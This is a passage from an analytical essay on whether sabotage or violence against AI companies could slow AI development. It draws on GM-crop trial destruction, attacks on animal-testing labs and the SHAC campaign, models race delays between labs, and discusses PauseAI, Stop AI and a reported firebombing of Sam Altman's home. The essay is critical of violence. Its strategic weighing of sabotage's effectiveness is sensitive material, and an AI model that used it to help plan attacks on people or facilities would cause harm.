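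The departures were also gradual and voluntary, and most of the eight stayed in the field, so they show what happens when knowledge moves, not when it disappears. Some knowledge of how to train the largest models is held mainly by a fairly small number of people, because companies no longer publish all of it. Suddenly losing a whole team would presumably hurt a lab far more than losing one person, but other labs would still have similar teams. The claim that no AI researcher is essential is therefore probably right about the field but sometimes wrong about a particular company over a period of months.

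The growing use of AI in research also makes researchers' labor easier to replace. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading labs and do an increasing share of the research. A lab can run as many copies of a model as it has chips for, and unlike Ringach, a copy has no family for activists to threaten. The people who choose what the copies work on may become more valuable for a while, since each of their decisions directs more work. But a lab that lost some of its staff could replace more of their labor with computing than it could have a few years ago, though it would then need more chips, which are already in short supply.

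## What happens when rival companies and countries keep building?

A company that loses a building or a team can usually replace it. Even if it had to stop work altogether, its competitors at home and abroad would carry on. Earlier militants faced the same obstacle, though people who doubt that sabotage could slow AI sometimes present it as new. Opponents of genetically modified crops and of animal testing got much of what they wanted in some countries, but the same work continued in others, and occasionally the people doing it moved.

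### Europe stopped and the Americas kept planting

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory. The first American cargo of GM soybeans reached Europe in 1996, during the scare over mad cow disease, and public opposition grew quickly. *The GMO case in France* (Kuntz, 2014) describes what followed in France. Kuntz is a plant scientist who supports the technology and is plainly angry about how it was treated. In June 1997, members of a radical farmers' union and environmental activists destroyed a rapeseed trial run by Monsanto, the American company that developed most GM crops. Two years later, activists began attacking publicly funded research as well, and in the summer of 2003 they destroyed 25 field trials.

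In June 1999, France and six other countries formed a minority large enough to block any new approval of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in the European Union (EU), which amounted to a moratorium. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* counts 1,687 notifications of planned field trials from 1991 to 2001 and 868 from 2002 to 2018, a fall from roughly 150 a year to 50. Hundleby and Harwood (2018), in *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing*, report that the number of trials fell by a further 90% between 2010 and 2016.

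Farmers elsewhere kept planting more GM crops. In 2018, farmers worldwide planted 191.7 million hectares, of which Spain had about 0.1 million and Portugal less, according to ISAAA (2019), an organization that promotes the technology. The total reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, including 70 million in Brazil (AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026)). That year's increase of 5.3 million hectares was around 50 times the area Spain planted in 2018.

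Europe also kept importing GM crops that it didn't grow. Hundleby and Harwood put the EU's soybean imports at over 19 million tonnes a year, mostly GM and mainly for livestock feed. Romanian farmers had grown GM soybeans since 1999 but had to stop when Romania joined the EU in 2007. Within two years, the area planted with soybeans dropped by 70%, and Romania, until then an exporter, was importing vegetable protein.

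Brazilian farmers would presumably have planted GM soybeans whatever Europe did, so most of the growth overseas wasn't strictly displacement. A clearer example of displacement is the German chemical company BASF, which announced in January 2012 that it would end GM plant development in Europe and move the work to the United States. A board member blamed the lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians (DW's *Giving in?* (2012)). Both problems apply to AI, since a blocked project can move and rivals are already building.

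### How much of the halt did sabotage cause?

The dates suggest that politics did more than sabotage to stop commercial planting. The French government first refused to allow GM maize in February 1997, four months before activists destroyed the Monsanto trial. The next government permitted it. Between 2005 and 2007, while activists were still attacking fields, French farmers expanded their GM maize from 493 hectares to 21,200. A government ban in early 2008 stopped them. According to Kuntz, environmental groups had negotiated a promise of that ban the previous summer.

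Sabotage worked better against research. Activists twice destroyed a trial of virus-resistant grapevines at a French public institute, which then abandoned the research. BASF had to guard the test sites of its GM potato constantly, and security added £180,000 to the cost of one British wheat trial. But the last French trial, of poplars, ended in 2013 because a minister didn't answer a request to extend it.

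In 2023, a researcher who had joined AI protests estimated that protests raised the probability of Europe's moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six expert historians. The estimate covers all kinds of protest and doesn't separate out sabotage, although he thought destroying trials had helped make trials rarer.

He also credited Green parties in government, campaigns that persuaded supermarkets to drop GM ingredients, and each country's freedom to set its own rules. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made people more suspicious of GM crops, though neither was related to them. French opposition rose from 46% to 65% between 1996 and 1999.

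He then made rougher estimates for five other technologies:

| Decision | Contribution of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on cooling the planet | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Ronald Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar experiment to SCoPEx | 10–30 |
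| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These numbers are little more than informed guesses. He spent only a few hours on each of the other technologies. He also picked cases in which somebody had held a technology back, so we can't tell from the list how often protest fails. He originally measured protest's contribution as 100% minus the chance of success without protest, as if protest had made success certain, but corrected the definition after a reader noticed the problem.

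Still, his estimates are lower for international agreements than for national decisions on the same subject. For CFCs they fall from 5–25 points to 1–10, and for nuclear weapons under Reagan from 20–40 to 5–15. If that pattern is real, it is bad news for people who fear extinction from AI, because they need an international agreement.

He expected AI companies to respond less than biotechnology firms to campaigns against their products. Biotechnology firms depended on near-term sales, whereas OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022 and kept building. People also use AI for so many things that a boycott would be hard to organize, and many of the best models were free. The argument about sales is weaker now that the leading labs have many paying customers to lose.

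GM crops also mattered much less to governments as a source of national power. One reader thought this ruined the comparison, arguing that none of the industries on the list could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and that policymakers saw none of them as uniquely important to competing with other countries. The researcher replied that Reagan's advisers had resisted arms control on security grounds and that some Swedish politicians had considered nuclear weapons essential. This reply addresses the point about competition between countries better than the point about lobbying money.

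### Did animal experiments move abroad?

Huntingdon's move to the United States is one example of displacement in animal testing. A more recent one is the laboratory of Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist who experimented on monkeys in Tübingen, Germany. In 2014 an animal-rights group placed a caretaker there who secretly filmed for six months. After German television showed some of the footage, around 800 people demonstrated outside, and Logothetis and his family received death threats. In 2020 he announced that the laboratory would move to China, according to The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging* (2021).

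National totals seem to fit the same story, but East Asian countries might well have expanded their primate research even if no European laboratory had closed. The EU used about 6,000 primates in 2011, down from nearly 10,000 in 2008 (The Scientist's *As Primate Research Drops in Europe, Overseas Options Appeal*), although the fall was only 28% by another count. The Economist found that primate research in Europe and America had been flat or falling for five years while it grew in China and Japan, and it attributed most of the East Asian growth to new and expanding domestic programs.

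Scientists have often predicted that many researchers would leave. *Activists Ground Flying Monkeys*, in Scientific American, quotes the Oxford neurosurgeon Tipu Aziz, whose "gut feeling" was that more and more researchers would go elsewhere. He may have been right, but scientists who want fewer restrictions have a reason to warn of departures.

The most careful test of whether research moved abroad found no clear trend. *No clear trends in expatriation of non-human primate research from Switzerland* (Sousa, Berezowski and Rüegg, 2021) examined 120 studies published between 2004 and 2017 by researchers with Swiss connections. Of these, 43 were done only in Switzerland, 38 only abroad and 19 in both, while the other 20 gave no location. The share done entirely abroad showed no trend (p = 0.91). The share done in both places rose, but the increase was just short of statistical significance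 (p = 0.054) and could be an artifact, since papers became more likely to state where the work took place.

This method would miss a case like Logothetis's, because once a scientist left Switzerland and gave up his post and funding there, his later work would drop out of the sample. Some laboratories do move, but nobody has shown that the moves offset most of the reduction at home.

### How long would stopping the leader delay everyone?

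When a laboratory moves abroad, the number of animals saved at home overstates the total number saved. A race adds a different problem, because the danger arrives when the first developer gets there. Suppose the leading AI developer would reach some dangerous level of capability on a certain date, and the next developer would reach it *g* months later. Something now delays the leader by *D* months. The first arrival is then either the leader, *D* months late, or the rival, *g* months after the original date. The frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has, therefore slips by no more than the smaller of the two:

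delay to the frontier ≤ min(*D*, *g*)

If sabotage delays the leading AI company by six months and its closest rival is two months behind, the world gains at most two months. The other four months affect only who finishes first. The gain could be even smaller, because the rival might hire the leader's staff, win its customers and finish sooner.

More rivals make a long delay harder to achieve. If three developers are two, four and seven months behind the leader, holding the frontier back by six months would require delaying the leader by six months, the closest rival by four and the next by two. A law can cover every company in a country at once, so only foreign rivals could then catch up during the delay.

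However, the rule holds only if the rival would have made the same progress by itself, and followers often depend on leaders. They read the leader's papers, hire its engineers, and learn from its products which approaches work. They can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had done this with OpenAI's models.

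A rival may be *g* = 2 months behind the leader only because it copies, and would need *h* = 8 months on its own. If the leader loses *D* = 6 months, the rival has nothing to copy, so the leader still arrives first and the frontier slips by the full six months. The frontier's delay is then min(*D*, *h*) instead of min(*D*, *g*). The gap between two companies' releases can therefore lead people to underestimate the effect of delaying the leader.

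### How far behind are the followers?

Release dates, a rough measure of *g*, suggest that it has shrunk since 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its American rivals took about a year to match it. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later, in January 2025. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could download the trained model and run it.

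In late 2026 the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The gap between the American leaders is probably no more than a few months and may be weeks. But the leading labs have stronger models that they haven't released, so nobody outside them can measure the actual gaps.

If one American lab stopped, it might delay frontier AI by only weeks. If all of them stopped, the delay would last at most until Chinese labs caught up, which would take some months if those labs can continue unaided and longer if they rely heavily on American work. Copying probably matters less among the leading American labs, which all do a lot of original research and often pursue similar ideas at the same time.

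Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, closing the company that made it can delay the next version but doesn't remove the copies. The crop and animal cases lacked this complication.

### Why was a regional halt enough for crop protesters?

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth both welcomed BASF's departure, although the company was only moving its research across the Atlantic. Friends of the Earth's food campaigner called it "a good day for consumers and farmers". That makes sense for someone who objects to GM crops in European fields, because a GM soybean field in Brazil doesn't affect a farm in Bavaria.

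Many of the protesters' aims were regional in this sense. A Greenpeace representative said at a French public debate that the group rejected the sort of society GM crops belonged to but was not afraid of the crops themselves. France's environment minister, a Green, thought the main issue was farmers' independence from large food companies. Europe could pursue both aims within its own borders. Campaigners who wanted to end GM farming worldwide, or to keep GM feed away from European livestock, achieved much less.

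Residents who oppose a data center are in a similar position to the first group, but people who fear that AI will cause human extinction are not, because they need the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky argues for.

A regional rule can affect producers outside the region. Hundleby and Harwood argue that exporting countries have to consider whether growing GM crops would lose them European buyers. A large market could put similar pressure on AI companies that want its customers. But Europe's buying power didn't stop GM planting from reaching a record high, and it would have even less influence over a government building AI for its own military.

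### Could violence speed up the race?

Violence could also change how fast rivals build AI. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, posted on the same forum as Yudkowsky's essay, argues that attacks would increase the risk of extinction. It lists 18 reasons, three of them directly about the race, but cites no evidence for any of the 18.

The essay predicts that leaders who fear for their lives would rush to seek safety in technological superiority. If an attack on the leading developer prompted a rival two months behind to cut three months from its schedule, AI would reach the same frontier a month earlier than without the attack. This is conjecture. Vail and Oxford carried on after arson, but they finished late, and neither was in a race. AI companies also already have strong reasons to hurry, so fear may not make them much faster.

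The older cases better support the prediction that sabotage leads to secrecy. Kuntz argues that a 2001 French court ruling, after which the authorities disclosed the locations of GM trials, made later destruction easier. Anyone who learns that lesson will disclose less. But the essay goes much further, predicting that labs will classify research, cancel outside audits and remove whistleblower protections, all of which would hide dangers from the public. A lab can guard its buildings without hiding its safety test results, and no evidence shows that the April 2026 attacks made any lab hide them.

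The third worry is that an attack could make an agreement between the United States and China harder to reach. According to the essay, the Chinese government would stop dealing with any movement it associates with violence. That seems plausible for meetings with activists, but governments negotiate treaties mainly with other governments. An attack would do more damage if officials in either country began to see a treaty as a concession to terrorists. This is conjecture too, but the consequences of being wrong would be serious.

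The essay's readers raised fair objections. One thought that violence would come from a separate faction, and that militant environmentalists had had little effect on the mainstream climate movement. Another pointed out that supporters of violence were unlikely to correct the essay's mistakes in public. Its author conceded this and said that two AI systems had checked the draft. One of them had suggested including the best case for violence, but the author declined, for fear that someone would quote it out of context. The essay's list of 18 harms and no benefits is therefore best read as a set of hypotheses.

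### Is the race an excuse?

Halting one developer gains little time if its rivals keep building. This counts against sabotage, but it also gives every developer a reason not to stop. Each can say that its own withdrawal would delay AI development by only a month or two, and each may be right, but if they all act on this reasoning, none of them will stop.

This reasoning wrongly treats the other developers' decisions as fixed. If the rivals who are two, four and seven months behind work independently, the frontier slips by two months when the leader stops alone, by four when the closest rival also stops, and by seven when the third developer joins them. Two labs that would each stop if the other did may both continue because neither can be sure that the other will stop.

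Governments have sometimes given up a strategic technology even though their rivals kept it. Sweden could have built nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally abandoned its program in 1968, while the superpowers kept their arsenals. However, Sweden had less to gain from nuclear weapons than a leading AI country has from AI, since Swedish officials doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone.

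Some signs also suggest that governments could coordinate on AI. In November 2023 the United States and China were among 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. A year later the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI.

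None of these steps limits what anyone may build, and the evidence is mixed. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed. A real limit would also need inspections, because each side would want proof that the other had stopped. This is a practical test of people who say they would stop if their rivals did. If they mean it, they should want workable inspections and be willing to accept them at their own data centers.

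## Can a small movement expect what larger movements got from their militant wings?

Inspections of that kind would need much more political support than campaigners against extinction from AI have today. Radical environmentalists and animal-rights militants acted on the edge of movements with millions of supporters, and some people credit them with making everyone else in those movements look reasonable. A smaller movement might get the blame without that benefit. Its size may matter much more for recovering from the reaction to sabotage than for committing it, which takes very few people.

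### How large are the groups that fear extinction?

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. By mid-2026 PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries, thousands of supporters and about 200 new volunteer applications a month, on less than $600,000 in three years. In an appeal to donors at that time, it said its money would run out in October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive, wanted about $1 million to grow as planned, and could use $3.5 million well. Its first self-supporting chapter, in France, had more than a hundred paying members.

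PauseAI US, a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, reports over 50 local groups in 25 states and 194 meetings with lawmakers. On a fundraising page, it described $100,000 as more than a third of what it needed for 2025, which puts that year's budget below $300,000. The Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *PauseAI US* (2026), lists another $200,000. PauseAI's British chapter was poorer. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, it had no money beyond June 2026, although it was still organizing protests that fall. Stop AI seems to be smaller still. Goldman mentions five co-leaders and protests at company offices in San Francisco.

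Protest attendance has grown quickly from almost nothing. Two people came to PauseAI's first British protest in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). About 300 marched in London in February 2026, in what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest up to then. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at a rally on 21 November at around 1,000, while Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* mentions only "hundreds" in London that weekend.

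Crowds in San Francisco, where several frontier labs have their headquarters, were smaller. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people in September. More than 100 gathered outside Anthropic when its shares began trading in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026). Elmore once explained the low numbers by saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", a remark quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

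These figures leave out many sympathisers. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for an American protest on 20 October, including the union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that the protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation. A nurse could want both without expecting AI to cause human extinction.

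The wider cause also has money, though little of it reaches the protesters. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that political committees favoring AI safety became a major source of campaign funds before the November elections. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls the grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates is not a neutral judge, having worked full-time in grassroots advocacy, but PauseAI's budget supports the point.

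The organizations around the earlier militants were much larger than those in AI activism. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group founded in 1892, had roughly 700,000 members in the early 2000s, not long after the ELF's attacks peaked. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) claimed about as many, and Greenpeace had more than two million supporters worldwide. These groups had lawyers, lobbyists and decades of dealings with officials. A senator appalled by the fire at Vail could talk to many other environmentalists, and most voters had formed their opinion of environmentalism long before they heard of the ELF.

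### How many people does it take to act, and how many to absorb the reaction?

A small group can carry out attacks, so the small size of catastrophic-risk activism is no reason to expect that it will produce none. SHAC began with three people, and in the Operation Backfire case, American prosecutors charged 11 people in January 2006 with 17 attacks in five western states.

Attackers need not belong to any group. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. Suppose ten million people seriously fear extinction and one in five million of them turns violent. That makes two attackers, whether the organized movement has a thousand members or a million. Because the number of attackers depends on how many people hold the belief,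 a small movement could have as many to answer for as a large one, with fewer organized members to do it. AI activism may be unusually exposed to this problem, because fear of AI has spread much faster than the organizations have grown.

A small movement could have more trouble with the reaction to an attack because the attack would make up more of its news coverage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that newspapers print 50 stories a year about a small movement's lawful work and 5,000 about a large one's. An attack that leads to 200 stories would then account for 80% of the small movement's coverage that year, but only about 4% of the large one's. PETA gave the ELF $1,500 in 2001, and PETA's opponents brought this up for years, but most Americans already knew PETA for other things.

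PauseAI's strategy makes it even more vulnerable. Its leaders say a member of the European Parliament told them she agreed with them but couldn't act without public support. They therefore use marches mainly to show politicians that voters care, and they cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that a movement impresses the powerful through its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A group with few members has to rely more on looking worthy, and an attack in its name damages that image. In its own list of ways it could fail, PauseAI rates association with violence as "catastrophic" unless the group responds fast.

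On the other hand, a little-known movement has more to gain from attention. The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was a first, rough test of which effect is stronger. The Future of Life Institute published its grant to PauseAI US a month later, the surge in sign-ups came five months later, and in November PauseAI held what it described as its largest rally. The movement evidently survived one attack that injured nobody.

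Crediting the attack with the growth would be just as wrong. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told Foot that everything changed when an AI researcher publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stories about AI agents hacking companies appeared around the same time. Nobody knows how many more people would have joined without the firebomb, and the result might have been completely different if the attack had killed someone.

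### When do militants help moderates?

The sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect in 1984, after studying who funded the American civil rights movement. In the 1960s, white donors gave more to moderate Black organizations as more radical ones became prominent, and he found no sign of the white backlash that many people had assumed. Later experiments on climate and animal advocacy also found that radical tactics could raise support for moderates. But other researchers found that extreme actions made people identify less with a movement, including its moderate groups.

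A militant wing can help a movement when donors or legislators who dislike the radicals turn to a more moderate group with a similar aim. To do that, they have to know the moderate group exists and see that it differs from the radicals. This is probably the main reason size matters, since a large movement usually has moderate organizations that people have heard of.

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, tested for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, members of the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again shortly afterwards. Between the two surveys, support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

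The rise alone is weak evidence, because a United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time and could have caused it. The researchers therefore checked individual changes and found that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to increase more in their support for Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and their identification with it (p = 0.004).

The link explains only part of the change, however. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 extra points of support, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. If both figures are in ordinary scale points, the protests would account for:

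0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points

Average support rose by 0.06 points, so about two thirds of the increase must have come from something else, perhaps the summit. Even the remaining third may not be an effect of the protests. Someone who became more interested in the climate that fortnight for another reason would probably have read more about both groups. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have made the contrast between them sharper than usual.

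Friends of the Earth gained support, but there was no clear sign of a similar effect on support for the climate policies it campaigns for. Support for those policies rose overall, but people who had heard more about Just Stop Oil were no more likely to have changed their minds in favor. The association was slightly negative and could easily have been chance (p = 0.19). There were also weak signs of polarization, with people who already disliked Friends of the Earth turning further against climate policies. This result might satisfy a charity that needs donations, but people who want a treaty on AI need support for the policy itself.

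Research on violent movements is less encouraging. In 2021, the psychologist Nima Orazani and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies and found that nonviolent movements win more support from outsiders than violent ones do. But their meta-analysis compared attitudes toward violent and nonviolent movements, whereas the radical flank effect is about what happens to peaceful groups when another group turns violent.

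Neither result can be applied directly to sabotage by a few people who fear AI. Just Stop Oil's members blocked traffic in the open and let the police arrest them, which frightens people much less than an anonymous fire. And about half of the British public already supported Friends of the Earth before the protests began, so the contrast with Just Stop Oil could build on existing support. Social Change Lab suggests that the effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily distinguish the radicals from the moderates. A closer test would be to survey people about PauseAI before and after an act of sabotage. Pollsters can't predict an attack, but regular surveys of the same people would give them the "before" figures if one occurred.

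### Can the public tell the AI groups apart?

For now, the public probably can't tell AI protest groups apart. Even Goldman's article, which explains the differences between PauseAI and Stop AI, introduces them as two anti-AI groups with similar names. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the suspect a likely "Pause AI follower" in one update and added the group's denial in the next.

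Even people who want to join can mistake one group's views for another's. PauseAI publicly disowned the leaders of PauseAI US in 2026, mainly over their attacks on the character of people who work at AI companies. In the discussion that followed, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one person recalled hesitating to join the British group because they thought it endorsed Elmore's confrontational style. If a sympathizer can't tell apart two organizations that both reject violence, a frightened stranger is unlikely to tell either of them apart from someone who carries out a firebombing.

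Some commenters thought the two organizations could still help each other, with one confronting AI companies and the other offering them a way out. Others defended Elmore and thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a breach of nonviolence. One of them blamed funders, saying that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major donor, had refused to fund anything it considered similar to a call for violence, even jokes by fictional characters. If that is accurate, a small group can lose funding even when nobody has committed violence. The Sierra Club had hundreds of thousands of dues-paying members, so it did not depend on a single donor's judgment.

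### How did the groups deal with violent people?

Catastrophic-risk groups faced this problem before the attack on Altman's home. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's two founders, had threatened to go to the company's offices and murder people. Goldman reports that Kirchner had suggested abandoning nonviolence during an internal dispute, in which he allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned violence at the time, and Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025.

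Elmore had expelled Stop AI's two founders from PauseAI before they started the new group in 2024. They wanted to commit civil disobedience, which PauseAI doesn't allow. Enforcing this rule protected PauseAI, which could truthfully say that Kirchner had left long before. But the split also put the people most willing to break the law together in a smaller group, with fewer moderates to argue with them. Most of those who stayed in Stop AI still kept to nonviolence, so willingness to commit civil disobedience is a poor predictor of violence.

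Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home, had been in contact with both groups but belonged to neither. According to PauseAI, he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says none of them explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Moderators considered one of his messages ambiguous and warned him, but they banned him only after the attack. One moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped on realizing that investigators might need them.

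On Stop AI's forum, he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with a firm "yes", and he stopped posting, several months before the attack.

It is hard to say what either group should have done differently. The December message seems ominous in hindsight, but campaigners constantly tell one another that it is time to act, and most mean something like writing to a politician. A firm rule against discussing violence keeps a forum respectable and denies a potential attacker an audience, but it may also mean that nobody hears from him again. PauseAI warned after the attack that people with legitimate fears and no peaceful outlet may act alone and without support. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, similarly saw nonviolent organizing as a way "to give people something other than violence to do".

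Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both groups, thinks they share the responsibility. She argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, in the same article, considers it wrong to blame violence on the groups' mere existence. Both may be partly right. A frightening message probably reaches some unstable people, but so do warnings about climate change or nuclear war, and a group that sincerely believes in the danger can't reasonably be expected to stop mentioning it. It can take care to tell people what to do instead of turning to violence, as both groups do.

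Small groups do have one advantage. Five co-leaders can notice when a colleague talks about giving up nonviolence, whereas the Sierra Club could never have known what all its members were planning. But the co-leaders can notice this only in people they know. Anyone can join a public forum, and a few volunteers can't tell much about a stranger from 34 messages.

### What would the movement lose inside the AI companies?

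People who fear extinction from AI have allies inside the frontier labs, where many researchers share the fear to some degree and a few say so publicly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill humanity. IBTimes UK's *100 Million Views* (2026) also quotes another insider, Evan Hubinger, who put the odds of that above 10% within a decade. Miller credited Coxon's warning with bringing so many people to PauseAI UK, and it probably did more for recruitment than three years of protests.

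Earlier militants had less to lose by alienating insiders. The footage that damaged Huntingdon came from someone who had gone undercover there, and people who test chemicals on animals presumably don't think their work endangers the world. Environmentalists also had many outside scientists to speak for them, whereas only people inside a frontier lab can describe what its unreleased models do.

A threat against a company's staff also threatens the employees who might speak out. The alleged threat to kill everyone inside OpenAI's headquarters covered anyone there who agreed with Moreno-Gama about extinction. After such a threat, a worried employee might keep quiet to avoid seeming to side with an attacker, and managers might start to treat dissent as a security problem. But Coxon's resignation, five months after the attack, shows that insiders at another company, at least, were still willing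 to talk. Frightened employees might also quit without becoming critics. Threats ended Dario Ringach's research on monkeys, but they did not turn him into a critic of animal experiments.

Harsh words can do similar damage without any violence. Commenters on PauseAI's split discussed Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees, including those who work on safety. One pointed out that safety researchers can write the papers that PauseAI shows to politicians, and have little reason to help people who plan to prosecute them. Another replied that a trial is the lawful alternative to violence, and that anyone who believes a company is endangering all of humanity should want a court to investigate. That seems right in principle, but the movement may be too small to risk alienating the witnesses it would need.

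### Could enough people act together to stop AI by force?

Most condemnations of violence explain why a single attack would achieve little. In 2026 one writer also asked why people who fear extinction shouldn't coordinate larger-scale violence. The question came from a conversation with a friend, who said that he would want to kill the people building superintelligence if he thought it was possible, and therefore insisted that it was impossible. The writer considers violence immoral but left that objection out of the argument to answer somebody who thinks the stakes outweigh it.

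The writer answered that a secret conspiracy of thousands would be harder to organize than an open campaign for a worldwide ban. The attackers would also have to stop a large part of the industry before the rest could protect itself. Supporters of a ban don't go to prison if their campaign fails.

A conspiracy this large would also be hard to keep secret. If each of 1,000 conspirators independently had a 99.9% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them would keep it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each were only 99% reliable, it would fall to about 0.004%. And 1,000 is roughly the highest estimate of attendance at PauseAI's largest protest, which called for a lawful moratorium. A conspiracy of several thousand would need more people than the movement has ever brought to a protest, and would have to recruit them from groups that expel members for much lesser offences.

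The ELF's cells acted without each other's knowledge, so an informer could betray only the people he knew. This allowed many separate attacks over many years, but it also gave the targets time to rebuild and hire guards between attacks. A movement organized this way could not have halted a whole industry at once.

The comparison doesn't show that a ban is likely, and the writer wasn't sure that one would be desirable. It also doesn't address the hope that a few attacks will frighten the public into demanding a law, because that plan needs only a handful of people. The plan depends on voters blaming the AI companies rather than the attackers, and on legislators being willing to give the attackers what they wanted.

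## Are AI companies harder to wear down than the firms and universities attacked before?

SHAC concentrated on the banks, brokers and insurers that Huntingdon Life Sciences needed, and in January 2001 it came within days of closing the company. Its campaign is therefore the best evidence that militants can wear a target down. But Huntingdon was small and in debt and had few allies, and the leading AI companies differ from it in most of these respects.

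### A company in trouble before SHAC existed

Huntingdon tested drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals on animals for manufacturers that needed the results to satisfy regulators. In 1997, after allegations about animal care that included the television footage of the beagles, customers cancelled orders and placed fewer new ones. Its parent company, Life Sciences Research, gives these figures in its annual report for 2001, in millions of dollars:

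| Year | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Assets minus debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 104.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 28.6 |
| 1998 | 87.2 | 34.6 | 38.3 | 22.1 |
| 1999 | 94.2 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 14.9 |
| 2000 | 96.0 | 1.7 | 9.8 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 99.2 | 3.5 | 8.4 | −3.5 |

Huntingdon's revenue fell by 16% in 1998, before SHAC began in November 1999. It then rose every year, even while the campaign was at its most intense. The 1997 scandal did more visible damage to Huntingdon's sales than SHAC did.

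It also left the company dependent on its lenders. In September 1998 a group of investors led by Andrew Baker, who had run a large American chain of medical laboratories, paid £15 million for new shares, and others added £7.1 million. The banks agreed to keep lending £24.5 million until August 2000, and Huntingdon borrowed all of it. Its sales now nearly covered its running costs, but it had no way to repay the loan and would need someone to renew it.

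### The loan that fell due in January 2001

During 2000 SHAC pressured Huntingdon's shareholders and banks. The shares fell from as much as 28 pence early that year to below 2 pence in early 2001. At the lowest price, the company was worth about £5 million, less than a quarter of what it owed the banks. Its weak finances would have lowered the price anyway, so SHAC did not cause all of the fall. In December 2000 the New York Stock Exchange suspended the shares because the company's market value was below the required $50 million.

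By then the loan had shrunk slightly, to £22.6 million, and the banks were extending it for short periods. The last extension ended on 19 January 2001. On 17 January, British newspapers reported that ministers were urging Royal Bank of Scotland to renew the loan. Estates Gazette's *Ministers urge RBS to save animal lab* (2001), a digest of those reports, warned that Huntingdon would otherwise have to close and that multinational drug companies might then move their research abroad. On 20 January an American investment group, Stephens, took over the debt with two of the original banks.

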